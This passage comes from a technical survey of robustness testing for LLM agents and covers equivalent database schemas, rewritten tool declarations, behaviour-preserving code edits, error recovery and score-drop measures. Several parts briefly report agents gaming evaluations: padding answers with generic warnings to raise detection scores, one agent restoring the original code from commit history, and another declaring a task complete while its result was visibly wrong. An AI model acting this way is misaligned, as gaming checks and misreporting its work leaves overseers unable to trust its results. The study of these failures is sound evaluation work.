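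The two strongest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed hazards involving units far more often than mismatches between the documented format and the file's actual format. Sonnet missed none of 19 unit hazards and Haiku missed one. On format mismatches, Sonnet missed 18 of 19 and Haiku missed all 18. A single rate for noticing problems would hide this difference, and a test that used only unit changes would make both agents look very careful.

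Chen and Arifuzzaman then gave Haiku a different scaffold, with instructions to plan its goals, inputs and expected outputs before starting and to check its answer afterwards. Across 39 combinations of task and prompt, with three runs of each, the share of hazards that Haiku mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and from 0.57 to 0.74 for hazards that the prompt had not named. The average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. They conclude that silent failure depends largely on whether anything prompts the model to report hazards, and not only on what it can detect.

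The evidence for that is weaker than the totals suggest. In 22 of 147 runs with the original scaffold, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the grader rejected it. The new scaffold accepted such answers. Chen and Arifuzzaman estimate that this accounts for 0.087 of the 0.181 gain in task score, compared with 0.103 for planning and 0.011 for checking and retrying. These parts add up to more than 0.181 because some tasks got worse. They could not make the same correction for the warnings, so some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may also come from answers that the first scaffold had lost. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the new scaffold.

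Keywords are also an imperfect sign that an agent has understood a hazard. In one run, GPT-4o-mini repeated the documentation's vocabulary in its explanation but did not follow the documented policy in its code. Because the rates count only real hazards, an agent could also raise its score by adding a long list of standard warnings to every answer. A tester could detect this with a matched pair by counting the warnings on the clean file too. For example, if an agent reports a suspicious North sale in both versions of the sales table, it has not noticed the −1.

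## The same data under different schemas

Unlike renaming a column or shuffling rows, changing the schema moves the data into different tables, so the correct query changes even though the answer doesn't.

Two layouts are *equivalent* when a program can rebuild each one from the other without losing anything. Let $f$ convert data from layout A to layout B, and let $g$ convert it back. The layouts are equivalent if, for all data $D$ in layout A and all data $E$ in layout B,

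$$g(f(D)) = D \quad\text{and}\quad f(g(E)) = E.$$

Every question therefore has the same answer in both layouts. If the query $q$ is correct for layout A, then $q(g(E))$ is correct for layout B, because $g$ converts the data back to layout A before $q$ runs. The same definition works for an agent's tools, which *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) presents in several equivalent forms.

The sales table has at least two equivalents. One is a wide table with a column for each region:

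| North | South |
|---|---|
| 120 | |
| | 80 |
| 60 | |
| | 100 |

The other is the pair of tables from the start of the report, here called "regions" and "sales". Here is the query for total North revenue in each layout:

```sql
-- wide table
SELECT SUM(North) FROM sales_wide;

-- original table
SELECT SUM(Revenue) FROM sales WHERE Region = 'North';

-- two tables
SELECT SUM(s.Revenue)
FROM sales s JOIN regions r ON s.RegionKey = r.RegionKey
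WHERE r.Region = 'North';
```

All three queries return 180. The wide table needs only a sum, the original also needs a filter, and the two tables need a join as well. This order can reverse for other questions. To find the region with the most revenue, for example, a query on the wide table has to name every region's column.

Some layouts look equivalent but aren't. A table with one total per region (North 180, South 180) still answers the question about North, but nobody could recover the four sales from it. Less obviously, the "regions" table can include East before East has sold anything, while the original table has no place for a region without sales. A count of sales per region would then show zero for East in the layout with the "regions" table but omit East in the original. The two are equivalent only if every region has at least one sale.

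Testers can check a conversion by running it in both directions. They can also rewrite the reference query and compare results, as *LuthorSQL* (2026) did after renaming every table and column in eight databases. All 177 rewritten queries returned their original results. Comparing results is the weaker check, because it can miss errors such as the swapped region labels described earlier.

### Ten layouts from one design

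Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested whether models give consistent answers across equivalent layouts. They began with an *entity-relationship model*, which describes the kinds of things in a database, their attributes and the links between them, but doesn't specify any tables. Their first example was a social media site. To turn the model into tables, they varied three design choices:

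- *Subtypes.* A streamer is a kind of creator, and a creator is a kind of account. One table can hold all accounts, with a column for the type. Alternatively, each type can have a table for its extra attributes, which a query joins to the parent table, or each of the most specific types can have a complete table of its own.
- *Attributes with several values.* A tag's aliases can go in a separate table or in a list inside one cell.
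- *Relationships.* The producer of a video can be a column in the content table or an entry in a separate table that pairs videos with producers.

They combined these choices into ten layouts and filled them all with the same generated data. Some layouts followed one approach throughout, while others mixed several. Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a DeepSeek model each received the table definitions and one of 15 questions, and had to reply with a single SQL query without seeing any data. The researchers ran the queries and compared the results for all 45 pairs of layouts. They then repeated the test on a retail database, with clearer questions and some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

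| Model family | Pairs that agree, social media | Pairs that agree, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

Counting pairs makes the inconsistency look larger than counting layouts would. If nine of ten layouts give the same answer and one differs, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so agreement is 80%. If six give the same answer and the other four each give a unique answer, agreement is 33%. Gemini's score on social media matches the first case, and DeepSeek's matches the second.

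Many of the errors came from tables that combined several types. In one layout, live streams shared a table with other live content, which had no host. Gemini's query for the streamers with the most live streams didn't filter by type, so its top result was a blank host with 2,000 streams. In another layout, creators had no separate table, and a query about creators used the table of streamers. It returned 1,480 rows, compared with 2,843 from a layout with a creators table.

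Other disagreements are harder to count as errors. One question asks how many clips came from each live stream. In one layout, Claude's query included streams with no clips, but in another it omitted them because it read a table that listed only streams with clips. This is the East problem again, and the question doesn't specify which result is right. Seven of the 15 social media questions ask for a top 50 without a rule for ties, so two correct queries could return different lists. Ties probably don't explain most of the disagreement, since Gemini was almost perfectly consistent on four of those seven.

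The experiment also lacks a control for run-to-run variation, because each model wrote only one query per question and layout. For one question, DeepSeek wrote a correct query in one layout and a wrong one in another, even though the relevant tables had the same structure in both, so the difference could have arisen without any change of schema. There were no reference answers, so a model that made the same mistake in all ten layouts would score 100%. Because Kanchinadam and colleagues used only one set of data per domain, some faulty queries may have returned the same results as correct ones by chance. The percentages are therefore a rough measure of consistency and can't be read as error rates.

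### Which schema changes do most damage

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had reference queries in *EvoSchema*, so they could measure accuracy. They took questions from BIRD and changed the databases in ten ways: adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging either columns or tables. Only some of these changes preserve the information in the database. The table gives the share of queries that returned the correct result. Code Llama is a small open model that the researchers trained twice, first on the original databases alone and then on changed ones too. GPT-4 had no extra training.

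| Change | Information | Questions | Code Llama, original training | Code Llama, varied training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,068 | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Rename columns | kept | 947 | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Rename tables | kept | 1,063 | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Split columns | kept | 37 | 41% | 62% | 46% |
| Merge columns | mostly kept | 44 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Split tables | kept if rows still match | 824 | 38% | 46% | 47% |
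| Merge tables | kept if rows still match | 569 | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| Add columns | added | 846 | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Add tables | added | 1,014 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Remove unneeded columns | removed | 1,076 | 59% | 57% | 47% |

The tenth change removes a table that the question needs, so no correct query exists and the model should decline to write one.

Schema changes meant to preserve the data sometimes lose information. Merging a first and last name into "Mary Ann Smith" removes the boundary between them. One example merges patients' laboratory results into the patient table but keeps the patient's ID as the primary key. This allows only one row per patient, so a patient with two sets of results would lose one. The researchers used GPT-4 to split and merge tables, and found that about 30% of its output was of low quality. People spent roughly 175 hours checking these cases for the evaluation,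 but nobody checked the training data.

With the original training, Code Llama did much worse when tables were split, merged or added, and when columns were split. The three other open models showed the same pattern. However, each row uses a different set of questions, so the differences between rows aren't drops on the same questions. For example, the 569 questions with merged tables all involve at least two tables and were probably harder to begin with.

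Added tables are the best-explained case, although they involve no rearrangement. The original training prompts contained only the tables that each question needed, and the model learned to join every table in the prompt. This failed when a prompt included an irrelevant table. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this explanation by adding irrelevant tables to the training data and scoring the model's choice of tables from 0 to 100. Its score rose from 58 to 88 on schemas with added tables but fell from 72 to 67 on schemas with split tables. Training on every kind of change raised the two scores to 90 and 82.

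Varied training improved accuracy most with added tables and split columns, though the 21-point gain for split columns amounts to about eight questions. It did little for merged tables and lowered accuracy by a point or two on the original databases and the simplest changes. When the researchers also trained the model to decline questions with missing information, it declined about 84% of them, but also nearly 8% of the original questions, which it could have answered.

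GPT-4's scores barely changed, except on the small set with merged columns. Much of the open models' drop in scores seems to have come from training on one style of database rather than from the layouts themselves. All these models are old, but the *Same Data, Different Schemas* results show that newer ones can still be inconsistent when a layout combines several types in one table.

### Earlier benchmarks

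Two earlier benchmarks include tests that change a database's columns. In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced ADVETA, which either renames columns or adds distracting ones, such as "Grade" beside "Score". Renaming columns reduced accuracy by an average of 53.1% of its original value, and adding columns reduced it by 25.6%. They considered a change fair if human experts could still write the correct query.

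*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing equivalent layouts. Most of its 17 perturbations change the question or the reference query, but one replaces a column with others that carry the same content, such as a full name with a first and last name, or a column of degrees with three yes/no columns. The best model, Picard, fell from 88.7% to 43.7% on these questions. Replacing column names with synonyms lowered its score by 16.5 points, and abbreviating them lowered it by 10.2. Some of the column replacements lose information, though. For instance, when an age replaces a birth year, the solver can recover the year only if it knows the date of the data and whether each person had already had a birthday that year.

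### When an extra join makes the task harder

Splitting the sales table adds a join, and people make mistakes with joins too. Kohita (2025), in *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation*, cites experiments from 2001 and 2002 in which users were more likely to write faulty queries for *normalised* databases, which store each fact once and so need more tables. A lower score on a split table may therefore mean that the task became harder. Even a solver that understood the task would then make more mistakes, so the fourth premise of the inference from a score drop would fail.

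Kohita's own results seem to support this at first. Eight models answered simple questions about artificial data in one, two or three tables. All eight scored 100% with one table, but 38 to 51% with two and 21 to 26% with three. But five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score with three tables from 21% to 91%.

But six of the eight models scored exactly 21% with three tables, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent. Most failures came from the choice of join. An ordinary join drops records with no match in the other table, but the reference queries kept them. A request such as "List records where a ≥ 3" leaves it unclear whether the user wants those records, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing that they should be kept. If so, much of the drop comes from unclear questions and is weak evidence of difficulty or brittleness.

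More joins don't always lower scores. On a real database of academic papers, scores were lowest on the layout with the most duplicated data and the fewest joins. GPT-4.1 scored 61% on it and 79% on both of the more normalised layouts. The gap was widest for questions that required counting or averaging, because the models often counted duplicate rows more than once.

*Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the schema had little effect on large models with questions from real users. During the 2022 football World Cup, people put about 6,000 questions to the researchers' system. The researchers wrote reference queries for 400 of these in three layouts and kept 100 for testing. The first layout recorded a home team and an away team for each match, so a query for the score between Germany and Brazil had to allow for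 both orders. The second used more tables, and the third let a query look up either team against its opponent.

The reference queries averaged 1.78, 2.63 and 1.45 joins across the three layouts. With 30 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 37.0%, 37.5% and 37.0%. Two smaller trained systems gained 3 and 5 points between the first layout and the third, a difference of only three and five questions. These low scores don't rule out an effect that a harder test set would hide, but they show that a database layout that requires more joins need not lower a model's score.

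A tester can reduce the problem by comparing layouts that need the same number of steps. Besides the wide table, the sales data could go into one table per region:

```sql
SELECT SUM(North) FROM sales_wide;
SELECT SUM(Revenue) FROM sales_north;
```

Neither query has a join or a filter, so if an agent reliably solves one version and often fails the other, an extra join can't be the reason. The versions may still differ in difficulty because the agent has to find the right table or column, but giving them the same number of steps removes the most obvious difference.

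Another option is to explain the layout. On the retail database, Kanchinadam and colleagues gave the models the entity-relationship model and a description of how the tables represented it. Disagreement fell from about 28%, averaged over the four model families, to about 10%. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from missing information about what the tables meant. The remaining 10% is better evidence of a problem with the layouts, though run-to-run variation could account for some of it. One question that still gave every model trouble was which clothes went with the most accessories. The count for the same swimwear was five in one layout and four in another.

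An agent can learn from a description how the tables fit together, but it still has to write the join. A *view*, a stored query that users can treat as a table, removes that work. Zhang, Miao and Wang used views for this purpose, including one that combined atoms, bonds and molecules for a question on which a model had left out one of the three tables. Views, clearer names and smaller schemas together raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points.

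For the sales data, a tester could run the two-table version alone, then with a description, and then with a view that rebuilds the original table. If the agent's performance recovers with the description, that would suggest it didn't know enough about the layout. If performance recovers only with the view, that would suggest the agent had trouble writing the join. The original table should come with an equally detailed description, as with the data dictionary for column names.

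It also helps to run the change in reverse by merging two tables. The tester first has to check that merging hasn't duplicated any rows that the question counts. If the score then falls even though the query is shorter, extra steps are unlikely to explain the drop.

These controls matter for agents too, but the experiments on equivalent layouts asked for a single query and didn't let the model inspect the result. An agent that saw a blank name at the top of a list of streamers could look at the table and add the missing filter. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that searching the data and documents in several steps raised accuracy by 12 to 20 points over retrieving a single document. Their simulated company databases include schema changes, such as a café that starts recording milk choices on the third day and has no values for earlier sales. That change adds information,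 so the old and new tables aren't equivalent, and the gain doesn't show how well agents handle a pure change of layout. The spreadsheet benchmark by Shi and colleagues comes closer to testing this, with operators that reshape a table or spread it over several sheets.

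## Renamed tools, reordered fields and rewritten code

Besides data files, an agent reads descriptions of its tools, the results those tools return and, in software tasks, the code it has to repair. A tester can alter any of these without changing the task. One example from Rabanser and colleagues is reordering the fields in a tool's output.

### What a tool declaration contains

A model learns about a tool from its *declaration*, a block of text that the scaffold puts in the prompt. It gives the tool's name, a description, and a list of arguments with their types and any fixed set of allowed values. Here is a declaration for a tool that could answer the sales question:

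```json
{
  "name": "get_revenue",
  "description": "Add up all sales in one region.",
  "parameters": {
    "region": {"type": "string", "enum": ["North", "South"]},
    "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["dollars", "cents"]}
  },
  "required": ["region", "unit"]
}
```

The model uses the tool by replying with a call. A tester can declare the same action in other ways:

| Change | Tools in the declaration | Call for total North revenue |
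|---|---|---|
| None | `get_revenue(region, unit)` | `get_revenue(region="North", unit="dollars")` |
| Renamed | `sales_get_revenue(region, unit)` | `sales_get_revenue(region="North", unit="dollars")` |
| Arguments reordered | `get_revenue(unit, region)` | `get_revenue(unit="dollars", region="North")` |
| Split into two tools | `get_revenue_north(unit)` and `get_revenue_south(unit)` | `get_revenue_north(unit="dollars")` |

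Every call in the table returns 180. Reordering makes no difference to the program that runs the call, because each argument carries its name.

### Tool-schema bias

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, a study from September 2026, uses the term *schema bias* for systematic differences in an agent's success across equivalent sets of tools. The researchers wrote nine operators that change the tools. Two merge or split tools. Four alter a single tool by renaming it, reordering its arguments, nesting them inside another object or removing descriptions. The other three spread one action over several calls. In one of these, a "transaction", the agent has to open a request, set each argument in a separate call and then confirm.

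To keep the sets equivalent, a program translates every call back into the original action, which then runs in the original environment. Before testing any model, the researchers rewrote each task's reference solution for the new tools and confirmed that it translated back correctly. They ran about 50,000 of these checks and found three programming errors.

The main test has 2,748 requests in 12 simulated settings, such as home heating and calendars. A run passes only if the agent carries out exactly the required actions. If a call doesn't fit the current tool declarations, the environment rejects it with an error and the agent can try again. Nine open models ran all the requests with 32 sets of tools, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, ran them with 13 sets.

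Reordering arguments, nesting them or removing descriptions changed success by at most 4 points in every open model. Splitting tools also lowered success only slightly, but merging all the tools in a setting into one, with an extra argument to select the operation, lowered it by a median of 19 points. Spreading an action over several calls lowered success the most for most of the older models. The closed models' success also varied by 32 points across equivalent tool sets.

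The same format affected models very differently. Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% to zero when the merged tool had an operation argument and a separately labelled copy of every argument. It lost only 3 points when it could select an operation by filling in that operation's group of arguments. Qwen3.5-27B handled both formats almost perfectly but lost 64 points when all operations shared one list of arguments. That list doesn't show which arguments belong to which operation, so some of the loss may come from missing information rather than the format.

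Several controls separate the effect of wording from that of grouping. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 77% when it saw only the 13 to 18 tools in one setting, with their original names. It scored 71% when it saw all 168 tools at once, and 70% when each of those tools also had a category prefix, such as "climate", added to its name. The prefix itself therefore accounts for about one point of the drop.

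In another control, the researchers merged the 168 tools into 12. They compared groups of related tools under category names, the same groups under neutral names such as "group_01", and random groups under neutral names. Random grouping lowered success by 6 to 46 points in seven of eight models. Replacing the category names with neutral ones lowered it by at most 10 points. Meaningless names for individual tools greatly reduced performance only in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, probably because the descriptions still explained what each tool did.

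Many models chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. With merged tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly called the original tool names instead of passing those names to the merged tool. It gained 69 points when the environment accepted such calls.

The researchers' main remedy was to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeded at a task. They trained it on either the original tools alone or a mixture of seven sets.

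| Tools | No extra training | Trained on original tools | Trained on seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| Arguments reordered | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| All tools in a setting merged | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Agent must look up the tools first | 7% | 13% | 75% |

More practice with the original tools barely improved performance on the hardest formats, while the mixture largely restored it. Adding one sentence of instructions was a simpler, partial fix in some cases. It raised the score in the last row from 7% to 52% and the score with the merged tools from 36% to 64%, but did little for transactions.

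The training helps mainly with kinds of change the model has already seen. In a related experiment in which the model learned from example solutions, improvements carried over to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning on the mixture added an average of 3 points for formats in the training data and 0.3 points for other formats.

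### Changes that also alter the task

The schema study was designed to change only the interface, whereas broader robustness benchmarks mix harmless rewrites with changes that add, remove or falsify information. For *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 199 single-request tasks from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of change where applicable, producing 3,522 perturbed tasks. They grouped the changes by the parts of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment.

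| Part of the environment | Change | Effect on the task | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent reads | typos, reworded requests and descriptions | preserves the meaning if the rewrite is accurate | under 5 points |
| Action: the available tools | an extra tool with the same name or a similar purpose | preserves the task but makes the choice harder | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward: what makes one tool preferable | an extra tool with a different advertised cost or speed | usually adds a requirement, such as choosing the cheapest tool | about 40 points |
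| Transition: what follows a call | an error in place of the first result | preserves the task but withholds the result | about 30 points |

The drops are averages over 21 models, mostly small open ones, so they are weak evidence about current frontier agents. But they suggest that rewording is relatively harmless, which is consistent with the schema study.

The 40-point drop is harder to interpret, because an agent could now carry out the original request perfectly and still fail for ignoring the cost. The worst results came from variants in which the preferred tool has an abbreviated name. In one example, the user asks for the type of a gene mutation, and the agent can call either `mutation_type.find` or the new `mut_type.find`. Only the new tool counts as correct, but the request doesn't mention cost or speed, so choosing the old one is poor evidence of brittleness.

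Zhou and colleagues also tried *domain randomisation*, a method from robotics that varies the training environment so that real conditions seem more familiar. They replaced about 4,000 ordinary training examples with perturbed ones and trained a 3-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on perturbed tasks was 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for a public model trained in the same way on unaltered examples, and the two models scored almost the same on the original tasks. The drop from cost and speed changes was also smaller, at 33.1 points instead of 45.0, but the drop from extra tools with confusing names was not.

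Much of the improvement seems to come from training on the same kinds of change that appear in the test. Without cost and speed examples in training, accuracy on those tasks rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. With them, in a training set of the same size, it reached 30.3%.

### The stage where a tool call goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues designed *ToolRobustBench* to find the earliest mistake in a failed tool call. An agent that picks the wrong tool will also fill in the wrong arguments, so a grader that records only "wrong argument" can lead a developer to debug the wrong part of the system. Their scorer therefore traces each failure back through four stages: choosing a tool, understanding its declaration, filling in arguments and handling the result.

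The benchmark's 15,456 "instances" are runs, and all of them come from 48 original tasks. Seven models each attempted the originals four times, once as a baseline for each family of changes, and then every task under 14 kinds of change at three levels of severity:

$$7 \times \big[(4 \times 48) + (14 \times 3 \times 48)\big] = 15{,}456.$$

Of these runs, 1,344 use the original tasks. The models passed 97.9% of them, but their success on the perturbed tasks varied widely.

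| Change | Effect on information | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool renamed | mostly preserved, since the description remains | 93% |
| Tool description made more abstract | partly removed | 93% |
| Similar tools given similar names or descriptions | made ambiguous | about 90% |
| Request reworded, made vague, padded with distractions or contradicted | preserved only by rewording | 77% overall |
| Output fields renamed, reordered or regrouped | values preserved | 46% |
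| Output fields deleted | removed | 14% |
| Output given false or competing values | corrupted | about 61% |
| Call fails, or its status is unclear | withheld or made ambiguous; the correct response may change | 69% overall |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.)

When Zheng and colleagues changed the tools or the request, about nine in ten failures began with choosing the wrong tool. They checked this diagnosis on GPT-5.4-mini. Telling the model to reason more carefully about tool arguments did not change its score of 21 out of 30 on altered requests. On renamed tools, listing a clear alias beside each new name raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30, although this largely undoes the renaming.

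Changes to tool outputs lowered success the most, to an average of 45.5%. Deleted fields explain part of this, since the audit described earlier found that some of those tasks were hard or impossible even for a person. Without the deletions, the average would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four families.

One likely reason is that tool outputs repeat less information than tool declarations do. An agent that doesn't recognise a tool's name can read the description, but the result of a call often appears nowhere else. Nearly all the failures with altered outputs began when the model handled the result.

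The 46% for restructured outputs is the most surprising figure, because those outputs still contain all the values. The scoring may partly explain it. The model has to return the tool's original result, and if that includes the original field names, a model that read every value correctly but kept the new names would fail. Testers can avoid this by asking a question about the values, such as total North revenue, and grading only the answer.

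### Code that looks different and behaves the same

Code repositories suit this kind of test because software tests can check whether a rewrite has changed anything. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, wrote 14 operators that preserve a program's behaviour. Some resemble ordinary editing, such as renaming a local variable or exchanging the two sides of a comparison. Others add clutter, such as code that never runs. This fragment shows two changes:

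```python
# original
if region == "North":
    total += revenue
else:
    skipped += 1

# branches swapped, unused text added
if not (region == "North"):
    skipped += 1
else:
    note = "wrong total"
    total += revenue
```

Two of the operators add unused text containing strings or method names from the bug report, so an agent that searches for those words finds irrelevant code. The program still behaves the same, but the added text would also slow down a human programmer.

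Mahmud and colleagues applied each operator at every suitable place in three projects and ran more than 42,000 existing tests, all of which gave the same outcome as before. The researchers didn't repeat this check for each altered repository, so an error that these tests don't cover could have gone undetected.

The agents then tried to repair 54 real bugs from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) worked in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives a single agent a command line, while OpenCode has 13 tools and can pass work to subagents. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every original bug 20 times and each of its 20 different rewritten versions once.

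Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three bugs accounted for about two thirds of it, so the average is of little use for predicting how a rewrite will affect a particular repair.

The models' robustness rankings changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.5. The rankings also differed between benchmarks. Some of these reversals may be noise, because Mahmud and colleagues give an interval for each drop but don't test the differences between them. Qwen's change of more than 5 points is better evidence than MiniMax's change of about 2. Even so, a model's robustness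 score in one scaffold isn't a reliable guide to its robustness in another.

With the simpler scaffold, agents lost on average about half a point less on SWE-bench Verified and 1.8 points less on SWE-bench Pro. The rankings by number of bugs fixed barely changed, so an ordinary leaderboard would not have shown these differences.

It would also have hidden the extra work. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, rewriting the code raised costs in every combination, by 4.0% to 22.9%. Some agents undid the changes. MiniMax, for example, found the rewrites in one project's commit history and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. Agents had done this so often in versions with many decoys that the researchers limited how many files a decoy could appear in. A tester who commits the altered files to a visible history may therefore measure performance on the original code.

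### Errors that warn the agent and errors that don't

Unlike a single model call, an agent can read an error, such as the `KeyError` that pandas raised for the capitalised header, and try something else.

The schema study gives some evidence that error feedback matters. Merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 1 point on the simulated tasks, where the environment explained why it had rejected a call. It lowered the score by 67 points on BFCL, an existing benchmark of tool use, where the researchers discarded invalid calls without an error message or another attempt. The tasks also differed, so the missing error messages may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct comparison, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher with one set of merged tools when the environment rejected malformed calls, which gave the model a chance to reconsider, than when the environment guessed the intended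 action and ran it.

An error helps only if the agent responds well to it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the first result with an error, the public 3-billion-parameter model failed 808 times. It made no second call in 380 of those failures (47%) and a wrong second call in the other 428. After training on randomised interfaces, it failed 702 times, with no second call in about 240 failures and a wrong one in about 462. The training data contained no such errors, so the model seems to have become more persistent in general.

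Repeating a call makes sense after a timeout, but usually not when the credentials have expired. In both cases, *AgentRobustBench* gives credit only if the agent makes another correct call, while *ToolRobustBench* treats retrying after a refused permission as usually wrong. An agent that stops and tells the user about the expired credentials would fail the *AgentRobustBench* test, even though many users would want it to do that.

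In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied recovery in command-line agents. They had GPT-5.5 solve a task, identified an assumption its solution relied on, and changed the environment to break that assumption. They kept the change only if the original solution failed and an adapted one still worked. They left the instructions and grader the same and didn't tell the agents about the change.

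Seven models' average success on three benchmarks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. These drops are much larger than those for rewritten code, but Singh and colleagues selected changes that broke a working solution. The results therefore measure how well agents recover from a disruption, not how often an ordinary change would cause one. The altered tasks also often need extra steps, so any solver would probably do somewhat worse on them.

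In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background. The altered environment blocked `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out, and returned "Operation not permitted". In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, started the server without `nohup` and passed. In another, it kept trying `nohup` and failed.

A change of file format can be harder to notice because every command appears to work. In another task, the agent had to count the errors, warnings and information messages in some log files. The altered files used UTF-16, a text encoding that puts extra zero bytes between ordinary letters, so a standard search for "ERROR" returned 0. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the bytes and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In a run of GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, the agent also treated the zeros as suspect but repeated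 the search and reported them.

An agent can also spot a problem from its own output. One altered CSV file repeated its header row halfway down, and a script treated the extra header as a fourth software release. The task called for exactly three files, so a fourth showed that something was wrong, even without an error. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B opened the CSV and fixed the script. In another, it attributed the extra file to a blank line, tried to delete a file that didn't exist and declared the task complete with four files still in place.

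Noticing a change is only part of recovering from it. On the benchmark with the largest drop, according to a model's labels of the logs, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without explaining how to deal with it, the models regained an average of 72% of the success rate they had lost.

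## Separating a real drop from run-to-run variation

Drawing a conclusion from a drop in score also requires that the drop exceed run-to-run variation. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *CIVI* (2026), a study of agents that search for civic information, ran each model three times on the same 410 questions. Each model's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 points on average.

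As with GPT-3 and the renamed headers, a small range in scores can hide many changed answers. If the runs are independent, a typical range of 2.2 points over three runs means a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. For an agent that scores around 70%, this implies that it will miss roughly one in ten of the questions it got right in the previous run.

### Ways to measure a drop

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once in each version. It solves eight of the originals. On the perturbed versions, it fails two of those eight but solves one that it had failed before. Its clean score is $C = 0.8$ and its perturbed score is $P = 0.7$. The size of the drop depends on the measure:

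| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | $C - P$ | 10 points |
| Relative loss | $100(C-P)/C$ | 12.5% |
| Clamped ratio | $\min(P/C,\,1)$ | 0.875 |
| Conditional failure rate | new failures ÷ tasks solved originally | 2/8 = 25% |
| Loss per source question | new failures ÷ all tasks | 2/10 = 20% |

Rabanser and colleagues include a clamped ratio among their reliability measures, and Shi and colleagues report the last two. The relative loss makes the same drop look worse for a weak agent, since a 4-point drop is a 5% loss from a score of 80% and a 20% loss from 20%.

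The last two measures differ more when some tasks have many perturbed versions. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the agent solved original task $i$ and 0 if not, and let $a_{ij}$ record in the same way whether it solved version $j$ of that task. If there are $N$ tasks and task $i$ has $m_i$ perturbed versions, then

$$\text{conditional failure rate}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j o_i(1-a_{ij})}{\sum_i m_i\,o_i},\qquad \text{loss per source question}=\frac1N\sum_i o_i\Big(1-\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j a_{ij}\Big).$$

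An agent might solve two tasks in their original form, then fail all nine perturbed versions of the first and solve the only perturbed version of the second. The conditional failure rate is then 90%, but the loss per source question is 50%, because that measure counts each original task once, however many versions it has.

Other measures use the worst result or require repeated success. If $P_j$ is the score under operator $j$, the worst-case drop is $C - \min_j P_j$. A stricter version counts a task as solved only if the agent solves every variant of it. For repeated runs, the usual measure is *pass^k*, the probability that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. If the agent solves task $i$ in $s_i$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is

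$$\text{pass}^k=\frac1N\sum_i\binom{s_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, a task that the agent solves in four of five runs contributes 4/10 to pass^3, because four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes.

### What a harmless change looks like

Suppose an agent solves every task with probability 0.8, and a perturbation has no effect. The agent's average score will be the same on the original and perturbed tasks. But if the tester runs each version once, the agent will still fail, on average, 20% of the perturbed tasks whose originals it solved (the conditional failure rate), because it fails 20% of all tasks.

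The exact figure depends on how the failures are spread. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ in either version, the expected rate in a large test is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

If half the tasks have a success probability of 1 and half have 0.6, the clean score is still 80%, but the rate is $0.12/0.8 = 15\%$. The table lists the values of several measures for three agents that have the same clean score and are unaffected by the perturbation.

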